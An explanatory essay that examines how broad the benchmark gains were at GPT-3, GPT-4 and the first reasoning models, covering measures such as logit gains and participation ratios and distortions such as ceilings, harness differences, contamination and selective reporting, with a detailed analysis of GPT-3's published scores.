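# How broad were the benchmark gains at GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models?

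## What it means for many evaluations to jump at once

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. HumanEval consists of short Python programming tasks, and the score is the percentage for which the model writes working code. Any single benchmark tests only a small part of what a model can do, so developers usually publish a new model's scores on many.

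Three releases since 2020 have a reputation as step changes: GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. That reputation rests largely on a few famous results, which don't show the breadth of the gains, meaning how many evaluations improved, in how many domains, and how evenly. Large gains in competition mathematics with slight gains elsewhere are different from large gains everywhere, even if the headlines are the same.

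### How developers train and test language models

All the models in question are language models, neural networks that take in text and predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), one at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over a very large and varied body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The network learns some translation and arithmetic without being given either as a separate exercise, because each helps predict some of the text. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, cites evidence that the loss falls smoothly as models grow and that it correlates with performance on many separate tasks.

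Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model on a single task, with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and started again with a new dataset for the next task. Developers of chat models added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the developers train the model to give the kind people prefer.

Few-shot testing needs no task-specific training. The tester puts a few worked examples in the prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, then adds a new sentence for the model to translate. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once. They also tested with one example (one-shot) and with only an instruction (zero-shot). Because the model's parameters don't change, a tester can measure breadth by running forty benchmarks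 on the same model. When each task had its own fine-tuned model, scores on different tasks were less closely linked.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Users could get one from older models by asking them to work step by step, but models like the original GPT-4 gained little from being told to continue for longer, according to *The promise of reasoning models*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct answers.

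The best public description of the procedure comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, describes how DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base. Fixed rules set the reward by checking whether the answer matched, the code ran and the output followed the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, reports that its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It first fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied rule-based reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks. Next it fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples that included non-reasoning work such as writing, and finished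 with a second round of reinforcement learning across all kinds of request. A reasoning model is thus the product of both narrow and broad training, so a gain on a writing test, for example, need not come from training on mathematics.

### The three landmark releases

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier non-sparse language model (sparse models use only part of their network at a time). Its novelty was how much it could do from a few examples in the prompt.

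OpenAI released GPT-4, which accepted images as well as text, on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described its performance as human-level on a range of professional and academic exams. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the amount of computation used to train it.

The reasoning models arrived over seven months. OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a new finding, that performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. Because there was no single release at which to measure the gains, how large the step looks depends on which model one picks.

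### Three readings of the same scores

Treating a landmark release as a common shock means assuming that one cause moved nearly all the evaluations at the same time. This could happen because the scores all come from one network, so a better network can raise every one of them. The results at each landmark support this view. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. GPT-4 outscored its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on most of the exams OpenAI gave them. The full o1 outscored GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects. But such a count gives a one-point gain the same weight as a twenty-point gain, so it shows that the improvement was broad without showing that most of the gains were large.

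Others think the gains, at least for the reasoning models, were concentrated in mathematics and coding. They argue that reinforcement learning needs many attempts and an easy, reliable way to grade each one, which numerical answers and software tests provide. Epoch AI's essay predicts the largest gains where the pretraining text already contains much of the relevant knowledge and a program can easily verify solutions. Video editing meets neither condition, since an editor's fine judgement is almost never written down and someone has to watch the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reasoning systems as improving most in mathematics, coding and science. In OpenAI's own comparison, human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

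However, the favoured area is less sharply defined than "mathematics and coding" suggests. Epoch AI's essay counts grading by another language model as easy verification, and on that basis predicts gains in legal writing and theoretical research too. The argument from checkable rewards also does not apply to GPT-3, whose performance came from pretraining on general text.

The sceptical position is that capabilities rose steadily and only seemed to jump because the public saw them at widely spaced releases. Almost three years separate GPT-3 from GPT-4. An index that rises steadily by 6 points a year gains about 17 points over that gap, which looks like a leap to someone who sees only the two ends. OpenAI's GPT-4 report provides some of the best evidence for this view. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its pass rate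 on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth. Epoch AI also compared GPT generations using the research organisation METR's time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. This horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and Epoch AI judged both increases consistent with the long-run trend.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a smooth curve can look as if it has a jump when researchers have only five models to cover many orders of magnitude of scale. Still, OpenAI predicted a loss and one coding benchmark, and said in its report that certain capabilities remain hard to predict. Performance on individual tasks can also change abruptly even when the average follows a trend.

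The common-shock and concentration readings give conflicting accounts of where the gains fell. The steady-trend reading instead concerns whether the gains exceeded what anyone should have expected by that date, so someone who holds it can also accept that all the scores rose together. One reading may fit GPT-3 and another o1.

### Ten evaluations and one cause

Many evaluations are much more likely to jump at once if their gains share a cause. Suppose each of ten evaluations has a 10% chance of an outsized gain at each release. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them jump at once is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If a single cause drives them all, so that they jump together or not at all, the chance is 10%. The concentration reading falls between these two cases. For example, four mathematics and coding evaluations might share a cause while the other six move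 independently.

| How the ten evaluations are linked | Chance that all ten jump | Chance that none jumps | Average number of jumps per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 in 10 billion | 35% | 1 |
| Four share a cause, six independent | 1 in 10 million | 48% | 1 |
| One cause drives all ten | 10% | 90% | 1 |

These worlds differ in how the jumps cluster, but the last column is the same for all of them. Someone who followed only one benchmark, or who knew only the average number of jumps per release, could not tell them apart.

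Real evaluations will fall between fully independent and fully tied, and even a rare common cause makes a jump in all of them far more likely than independence would imply. Suppose one release in fifty brings a shock that gives all ten evaluations an outsized gain, and they otherwise move independently. If each evaluation still has a 10% overall chance of an outsized gain, the chance that all ten jump at once is 2%, almost all of it from the shock. Forecasting another broad jump therefore mostly means forecasting common causes, and the histories of individual benchmarks help little with that.

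Shah and colleagues regard sudden improvements as manageable for AI safety if they are not too large, frequent or general. Generality matters because most real work needs several abilities at once. A model that improves abruptly at only one of them is still limited by its weakness at the others, but a jump in all of them removes that limit.

### A jump or an acceleration

A "leap" can mean either a jump or an acceleration. A jump happens at one release, when a model scores well above the trend set by earlier models. An acceleration is a faster rate of improvement from then on. Either can occur without the other. The distinction matters to anyone preparing for the next model, because an acceleration keeps widening the gap above the old trend, while a jump adds to it only once.

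Reasoning models seem to have brought both a one-off jump and faster improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. For three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off step between them. The slope for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

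The sizes of the jump and the acceleration are easiest to see on one of the three, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score fitted from its results on about 40 benchmarks. In its analysis of data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. On the day o1-preview came out, the non-reasoning trend line stood at about 132.6 and the reasoning line began at 137.3, a jump of nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the old trend had otherwise continued, the faster growth would have added as much as the jump within about seven months and more than three times as much after two years, so the acceleration was the larger change on this index.

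The evidence for a step is also weaker than the evidence for a change in slope. The index scores for o1-preview (135.8) and o1-mini (136.6) are within the range of roughly 127 to 138 that Epoch AI's fit predicts for the next record-setting non-reasoning model at that date. The full o1, at 142.7 in December, is clearly above it. The date of the change is even less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the acceleration in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was on sale. That need not contradict a step in September. The two lines, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024, so fitting a curve that allows a change in slope but not a step will tend to date the change too early. Several smoothly accelerating curves, which include no step, also fit the individual measures well.

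The discussion so far measures jumps against time. Shah and colleagues instead ask whether capabilities jump relative to the inputs, meaning computation, data and research effort. GPT-3 was ten times the size of its nearest predecessors, so its capabilities could jump when plotted against time but fall exactly on the trend when plotted against the computation that went into it.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Its scores cover only about a year before the reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. But the three measures that did accelerate are weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same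 way on work that is harder to check.

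## How the breadth of a gain is measured, and what distorts it

An average gain cannot show whether a release improved nearly everything or mainly mathematics and code. A gain of 15 points averaged over five tests could mean 15 points on each, or 75 points on one and nothing on the other four. Comparing an earlier model's score with the new release's on each test distinguishes these cases, but making sure the scores are comparable is harder than calculating the differences.

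### From two columns of scores to a measure of breadth

The analyst first chooses an earlier model to compare with the new one. A comparison with the same developer's previous model shows the effect of whatever that developer changed, while one with the best earlier model from any company shows how far the release moved the state of the art. The analyst then keeps the evaluations that both models took, ideally under the same conditions, and counts how many scores went up, stayed flat or went down.

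Calling a score "flat" requires a margin, because scores vary by chance. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) puts the variation between runs with identical prompts at 1 to 3 points. Scores on short tests vary more. If a model has an even chance on each question, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is about 9 points on a 30-question test and half a point on a 10,000-question test. A 5-point rise can therefore be noise on one benchmark and a real gain on another.

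The count of rises and falls doesn't measure their size, and percentage points measure it poorly because a model already at 95% can gain only 5 more. The logit gain accounts for this limit. If a model solves a share p of the tasks, its logit is ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of its odds of solving a task, and the logit gain is the later model's logit minus the earlier one's. A gain of 0.69 means that the odds doubled. Moving from 50% to 60% is a logit gain of 0.41, while moving from 90% to 95%, which halves the failures, is a gain of 0.75. Ratings with no maximum, such as those on the competitive-programming site Codeforces, have no logit, but they can still be counted as rises or falls.

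Some evidence supports using the logit scale, but not using it exclusively. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known benchmark scores and tried to predict them from the rest, after transforming the scores in seven ways. With their preferred prediction method, logits gave a median error of about 4.6 points, among the lowest they found, but another S-shaped curve and a simple ranking of the models did practically as well.

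*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more basic objection. The logistic curve treats a move from 27% to 50% as equal to a move from 73% to 88% (both are gains of about 1), but that equality comes from the curve, not from any fact about the models. Conclusions that depend on the size of the gains are therefore less certain. The objection doesn't affect the count of rises and falls, because a higher score still usually indicates a better model.

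Two such measures summarise the list of logit gains. The median gain is the one in the middle, and a single huge result barely affects it. The participation ratio measures how evenly the gains are spread:

participation ratio = (sum of gains)² / (n × sum of squared gains)

Here n is the number of evaluations. The ratio is 1 if all the gains are equal and 1/n if one evaluation has the whole gain. Multiplying the ratio by n gives roughly the number of evaluations that share the improvement. The ratio means little without the median beside it because it ignores the size of the gains. Five gains of 0.01, for example, produce a ratio of 1.

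### A worked example with five benchmarks

Suppose an earlier model has taken five tests and two different successors take the same five. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Earlier model | Successor A (logit gain) | Successor B (logit gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 20% | 36% (0.81) | 90% (3.58) |
| Programming | 40% | 60% (0.81) | 43% (0.12) |
| Law exam | 50% | 69% (0.80) | 52% (0.08) |
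| Reading comprehension | 70% | 84% (0.81) | 73% (0.15) |
| General knowledge | 85% | 93% (0.85) | 86% (0.08) |
| Average gain in points | | 15.4 | 15.8 |
| Average logit gain | | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Median logit gain | | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Participation ratio | | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The averages are almost the same, and both successors improved on all five tests. But if changes within 3 points count as flat, A rose on all five tests and B on only one. B's logit gains sum to 4.02, and the square of that sum is 16.1. Its squared gains sum to 12.9, which is 64.5 when multiplied by the number of tests. The ratio of 16.1 to 64.5 is 0.25, equivalent to 1.25 tests out of five. A's gains range from 8 to 20 percentage points but are almost identical in logits.

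The participation ratio is harder to interpret when some scores fall. If four tests gain 1 point and the fifth is unchanged, the ratio is 0.8, but if the fifth falls by 1 point, the ratio is 0.36. A low ratio can therefore mean either that one test had most of the gain or that losses partly cancelled the gains. Only the number of tests that fell distinguishes the two cases.

Noise also lowers the ratio, especially when the gains are small. Suppose every test has a true gain of 0.8 and chance errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is about right for two scores near 50% on a 50-question test. Over a long list of tests, the ratio comes out near 0.8, when without noise it would be 1. If the true gains are all 0.2, the same noise lowers it to about 0.2. The gains from a minor release can therefore look highly concentrated even if every test improved equally, so it's unfair to compare its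 ratio with a major release's without allowing for noise.

### Why one cause can produce uneven gains

Successor B looks like a clear case of a narrow improvement, but its scores alone don't rule out a common cause. The simplest model of a common shock has one factor:

gain on benchmark b = loading of b × common shock + remainder of b

The common shock is a single number for the whole release. The loading is how strongly the shock affects a given benchmark, and the remainder is whatever affected that benchmark alone. This model derives from one that psychologists use to connect questionnaire answers to a hidden trait such as openness to experience, which Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. In the psychologists' model, each answer is a loading times the trait, plus an error.

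With one release and five benchmarks, the analyst must estimate eleven unknowns (five loadings, five remainders and the shock) from five gains, and many combinations fit any five gains exactly. B's gains could come from a shock of 1 with a loading of 3.58 on mathematics and about 0.1 on the rest, or from a small common shock and a large remainder on mathematics. Even without the remainders, doubling the shock and halving every loading would leave the gains unchanged. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) faced the same scaling problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* when they fitted a capability for each model and a slope for each benchmark, and they solved it by fixing one benchmark's slope at 1.

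The solution is to compare more than one release. If loadings are stable, a later release with half the shock should produce half of each gain, or 1.79 on mathematics and about 0.06 on programming. If it instead raises reading comprehension by 1 and mathematics by 0.1, no single factor with fixed loadings can explain both releases, unless the remainders account for most of the gains.

Loadings estimated from many models also limit how much unevenness a general factor can explain. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that all 133 benchmarks they collected loaded on the leading factor with the same sign, and that the largest loading was only about 2.3 times the smallest. Gains proportional to loadings within that range always have a participation ratio of at least 0.84, if each benchmark's gain is measured relative to its usual spread between models. On that scale, a ratio of 0.25 would be strong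 evidence of something beyond the general factor. However, more than three-quarters of their table of scores was empty, and they filled the gaps with predictions before computing the loadings, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

### Floors, ceilings and guessing

A benchmark can show a gain only if its questions are neither far too hard nor far too easy for the models being compared. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2, two predecessors of GPT-3, would both score 0% on the very difficult problems of FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so their scores would not show the improvement from o1 to o3.

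Logits help near the ends of the scale but fail at 0% and 100%, where they are infinite. Zeng and Papailiopoulos deal with this by moving such scores slightly inwards, but the gain then depends heavily on the size of the shift. If a model goes from 0% to 10%, replacing the zero with 1% gives a logit gain of 2.40, while replacing it with 0.1% gives 4.71. This arbitrary choice can make a benchmark that starts at 0% dominate the participation ratio, so it is safer to report such benchmarks separately.

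The highest achievable score is often below 100% because benchmarks contain mistakes. If 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, a perfect model would score 95%. On that test, a rise from 90% to 94% is a logit gain of 0.55 in raw scores. As a share of the questions that a model can get right, the same rise is from 94.7% to 98.9%, a logit gain of 1.65.

These limits affect measured breadth because tests reach their ceilings at different times. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in official reports on their models. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%. Most of these 27 tested common sense, mathematics, general knowledge or reading comprehension, while few of the programming or tool-use benchmarks had reached 80%. A new model tested on such a list has the most room to improve in programming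 and tool use, so gains that appear concentrated there may partly result from the choice of benchmarks.

Random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten. The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate g from the score and divides by 1 − g, to estimate the share of questions the model answered correctly without guessing. On a four-option test, it turns a rise from 30% to 45% into a rise from 6.7% to 26.7%, and increases the logit gain from 0.65 to 1.63. Skipping the correction therefore understates progress on multiple-choice tests compared with tests that require a written answer. The correction is unstable close to the guessing rate, where a chance difference of a point or two changes the result a lot.

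### Counting one test several times

Counts, medians and participation ratios all give each row of the table the same weight, so they depend on what the analyst treats as a separate evaluation. Suppose Successor B's developer splits the mathematics test into algebra, geometry, number theory, combinatorics and probability, and the model goes from 20% to 90% on each. The table now has nine rows, five of them with a gain of 3.58. The median gain rises from 0.12 to 3.58 and the participation ratio from 0.25 to 0.58, so a narrow improvement looks fairly broad even though the model has not changed.

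Published lists contain many overlaps of this kind. Deveci and Ataman's 52 benchmarks include MATH and its subset MATH-500, as well as SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs, and its public portion. They also include MMLU and two multilingual versions of it. A translated test also measures whether the model can do the same work in another language, but most of the knowledge it requires is the same.

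Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one column for each family of related benchmarks, because near-copies would be easy to predict from one another and their shared source could be mistaken for a common cause behind the scores. To measure breadth, one can go further and average the gains within each domain before comparing domains. This keeps ten mathematics tests from outweighing one reading test, although someone still has to decide how to divide the domains.

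### An outdated comparison model

The older the comparison model, the larger and broader the gain looks. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which Epoch AI later rescaled to make its Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scores 2.65, o3 2.51, GPT-4.5 2.09 and the original GPT-4 1.60. GPT-5's gain is therefore 0.14 units over o3, 0.56 over GPT-4.5 and 1.05 over GPT-4, so its gain over GPT-4 is seven and a half times its gain over o3.

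Most of the difference disappears when each gain is compared with the ordinary rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best available models improved by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, GPT-5's gain of 1.05 units over GPT-4 equals about 23 months of progress, and the two models came out 29 months apart. Its gain over o3 equals about three months of progress, and those two models came out nearly four months apart. Neither comparison is evidence that GPT-5 was above the trend on this scale.

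When a new model is compared with an old one, the breadth of the gain is harder to correct than its size. Scores on almost every benchmark will rise over 29 months, whatever happened at the last release, so counting the benchmarks that improved nearly always makes the gain look broad. There are also fewer benchmarks to compare, because developers tend to report newer models on different ones. Those that remain have been in use for years, and scores on many of them are close to the ceiling by the end of the period.

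### Unequal prompts and thinking budgets

A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples, the amount of text the model may write before it answers, and the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and records what it does. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% for the same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B, run with different harnesses. That difference of about 15 points would be a respectable gain for a new generation of models.

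Readers often cannot check how a model was run. In the database that Batzner and colleagues compiled, which covers more than 22,000 models, 98% of the entries do not identify the service or software that ran the model. Most also omit the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

The most striking recent case is GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two results the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long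 conversations so that earlier work isn't lost.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, "max" for the lower score and "high" for the higher one. The Standard harness still trails the Provider Adapter by 36 points when both use max (62.7% against 98.6%) and by 45 points when both use high (54.8% against 99.9%). Scores on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max, while those on the Provider Adapter stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

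OpenAI had already found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company turned on retained reasoning and the condensing of long conversations, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gave the new model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. Press reports compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from a different harness, Standard. TNW pointed out the mismatch in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that its own coverage had repeated it. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. That is still enormous, so the mismatch exaggerated a real improvement. Converting the scores to logits would add little, because ARC-AGI-3 measures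 how efficiently a model plays compared with humans, not the share of tasks it solves.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies because every model gets the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter comes closer to what customers get when they use a model with its developer's own tools. Neither is correct in general, but for measuring breadth, it matters most that the old and new models get the same harness on each benchmark. If a developer gives the new model a better harness on three benchmarks out of ten, the larger gains on those three will make the improvement look more concentrated than it was.

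Thinking budgets are harder to handle, because reasoning models improved partly in their ability to use a long chain of thought. Limiting both models to the same short answer would hide that improvement. But if the new model gets a hundred attempts at each problem and the old one gets only one, some of the gain comes from the extra computation and not from the model. Evaluators can report results both with equal budgets and with each model at its best setting, then check whether the same benchmarks show the largest gains in both comparisons.

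### Contamination and practice

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. Suppose two models can each answer 60% of the questions on a test, but the newer one has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, for a total of 68%. That is a gain of 8 points, or 0.35 in logits, without any improvement in ability.

Contamination can also look like a common shock. Popular benchmarks are on the public web, and one large collection of web pages may contain the answers to dozens of them. If a developer trains on that collection without removing the answers, many scores in unrelated subjects will rise together, as they would after a broad improvement. Unlike a broad improvement, though, the gain will not appear on new questions of the same kind. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the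 names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically.

A model can also practise the test task without seeing the test's own questions, for example by training on thousands of problems in the style of a mathematics contest. The resulting gain is real for contest problems and will show up on new ones, but it may be weak evidence of improvement in mathematics generally. In the one-factor model, practice adds to the remainder on the practised benchmark, whereas a contaminated web collection adds to many benchmarks at once. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention research that connects the second-largest pattern in benchmark scores to how much a model has trained on the kind of task being tested.

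Published scores often cannot show which of these has happened. Deveci and Ataman observe that models which do well on the existing tests in a domain often do worse when a new and harder one appears. The drop may be due to the added difficulty alone, or contamination may have inflated the scores on the old tests. Telling these explanations apart requires new questions as difficult as the old ones, which take a lot of work to write.

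### What developers choose to report

The company selling a model usually publishes the launch results and chooses which tests to include. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, and cites research showing that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between models' answers. Companies can also be selective about which benchmark results they publish. If successor B's developer published only the mathematics and programming results, readers could not know whether the other three scores had risen slightly, stayed flat or fallen.

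In a November 2025 paper, Deveci and Ataman traced how the selection changed by sorting their 52 benchmarks into seven kinds and tracking when the three companies adopted them. After 2023 the companies adopted many more tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge, images and video, and practical skills such as using tools and following instructions, but no new tests of reading comprehension or common sense. Deveci and Ataman suggest that this reflects both changing ideas of what counts as reasoning and the commercial value of coding and tool use. They also found that companies tend to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models do well on it.

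The claim that the companies adopted no new benchmarks for reading comprehension and question answering is too strong, because the paper's own table puts ECLeKTic, from 2025, in that category. The claim may still hold for reading in the usual sense, since ECLeKTic tests whether a model can use knowledge across twelve languages without any text to consult. The paper also lists WinoGrande among the tests that none of the companies used, although OpenAI's GPT-4 report includes a score for it. Neither case changes the general shift towards mathematics, code and practical tasks.

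The first reasoning models arrived while this shift was under way. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning from 2024 onwards favoured these models' strengths, which could explain part of the apparent acceleration that year. The new tests could also make a gain look broader or narrower than it was. A table made up mostly of mathematics and coding tests will show a nearly uniform rise if those are the areas that improved, so a narrow gain will look broad. If the same table keeps a few old reading tests on which scores were already near the maximum, those scores will barely move, and the gain will look narrow even if the model has become a much better reader.

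## GPT-3: many tasks improved, few records broken

GPT-3 is the easiest of the three releases to measure, because OpenAI trained seven smaller versions alongside it and published scores for all eight on the same tests. All eight had the same prompts and training data, so differences in their scores mostly reflect model size. The 175-billion-parameter model beat the version closest in size to GPT-2 on practically every test, but it set very few records.

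### Eight models that differ in size

The smallest of the eight models has 125 million parameters and the largest, usually called GPT-3, has 175 billion. Brown and colleagues trained each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of web pages, books and English Wikipedia. They tested every model zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot, without fine-tuning. They used mostly existing benchmarks but invented some tests, such as arithmetic problems and scrambled words, to see whether a model could learn a task that was unlikely to be in its training data.

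Their chart of the 42-benchmark average, which they offer only as a heuristic summary, rises fastest with size in the few-shot setting.

The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 can stand in for GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The few published scores for GPT-2 suggest that the substitute is fair, or slightly too strong. Without examples, GPT-2 scored 4% on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, and 55 on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage as a conversation. The 1.3-billion version scored 4.4% and 65.3. It was trained on GPT-3's larger and more varied data, so comparing it with the full model isolates the effect of size and probably understates the gain over GPT-2. The full model took about 132 times as much computation to train as the 1.3-billion version.

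### Gains over the 1.3-billion-parameter version

Brown and colleagues list the scores of all eight models in an appendix. Taking one score per dataset gives 51 tests, whose few-shot results are averaged by category below.

| Category | Tests | 1.3 billion | 175 billion | Average logit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing passages and stories | 3 | 62.7 | 84.5 | 1.17 |
| Factual questions, no reference text | 3 | 20.5 | 47.5 | 1.37 |
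| Translation | 6 | 23.1 | 33.8 | n/a |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 2 | 68.0 | 83.2 | 0.86 |
| Common sense and school science | 4 | 55.2 | 67.3 | 0.54 |
| Reading comprehension | 6 | 46.6 | 56.8 | 0.48 |
| SuperGLUE, a mixed set of language tasks | 8 | 58.4 | 72.0 | 0.73 |
| ANLI, deliberately difficult inference questions | 3 | 33.3 | 37.0 | 0.16 |
| SAT analogies | 1 | 40.6 | 65.2 | 1.01 |
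| Unscrambling words | 5 | 6.4 | 32.1 | 1.92 |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 1.7 | 49.6 | n/a |

Most of the scores are percentages of correct answers. Four of the reading tests use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and translation uses BLEU, which compares a translation's phrasing with that of a human translation. BLEU isn't a share of tasks solved, so it has no logit. Arithmetic has no usable average logit either, because the logit is infinite at 0% and 100%, and the smaller model scored 0% on four of the ten tests while the larger one scored 100% on another.

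All 51 scores went up, 48 of them by more than 3 points. The other three were the second round of ANLI, WiC (which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) and spelling words backwards, which none of the eight models could do. Some of the other gains are uncertain. One SuperGLUE dataset has only 56 questions, so chance could account for much of its 12.5-point gain. With an instruction and no examples, 42 scores rose by more than 3 points, 9 changed by 3 points or less, and none fell by more than 3.

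The median logit gain is 0.63 on the 30 tests outside translation, arithmetic and scrambled words, so the odds of a correct answer nearly doubled on a typical test. The participation ratio for these tests is 0.75, as if about 22 of them had improved equally and the rest not at all. Averaging the gains within each category before calculating the ratio raises it to 0.82.

The gains were broad but uneven. The full model improved most at recalling facts. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 32.1% to 71.2%, while its score on the high-school part of RACE, a set of English reading exams, rose only from 41.4% to 46.8%. On Winogrande, which asks which of two nouns a sentence refers to, the score rose from 59.1% to 77.7%. With the correction for guessing, that becomes a rise from about 18% to 55%, and the gain in logits roughly doubles, from 0.88 to 1.72.

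### What arithmetic does to the average

Adding the 15 arithmetic and scrambling tests to the other 30 raises the median logit gain from 0.63 to 1.01 and lowers the participation ratio from 0.75 to 0.38. The new figures arbitrarily count a score of 0% as half a correct answer in 2,000 and a score of 100% as half a mistake in 2,000. The logit scale exaggerates very small improvements in these tests. For example, spelling words backwards counts as a gain of 0.95, although the score rose only from 0.17% to 0.44%.

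The same tests account for most of the rise in the average over 42 benchmarks. The appendix contains exactly 42 accuracy and exact-match scores, so these are probably the ones in the chart. Their few-shot average rises 23.8 points, from 33.6% for the 1.3-billion-parameter version to 57.4% for GPT-3, and the 15 arithmetic and scrambling tests contribute 61% of that rise. The average of the other 27 rises from about 50% to 65%, a smaller but still large improvement.

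Eight of the ten arithmetic tests are addition or subtraction with two to five digits, so a model that learns to carry digits will improve on several of them together. Counting each test separately, instead of treating arithmetic as a single category, makes GPT-3 look better on average and makes its gain look more concentrated.

### Few records against specialised systems

GPT-3 looks far less impressive when compared with the best systems of early 2020, most of which other teams had fine-tuned for the specific test. The appendix gives an earlier best result for 35 of the 51 tests, and GPT-3 beat it on five. Two of these were translation from French and German into English, though Brown and colleagues doubted that the earlier results they had found were the true records. The other three were TriviaQA; LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage; and PIQA, which tests knowledge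 of how everyday physical tasks work.

| Test | Best earlier result | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 68.0% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| PIQA | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| SuperGLUE (average) | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| QuAC | 74.4 | 44.3 |
| RACE, high school | 90.0% | 46.8% |
| ANLI, third round | 48.3% | 40.2% |

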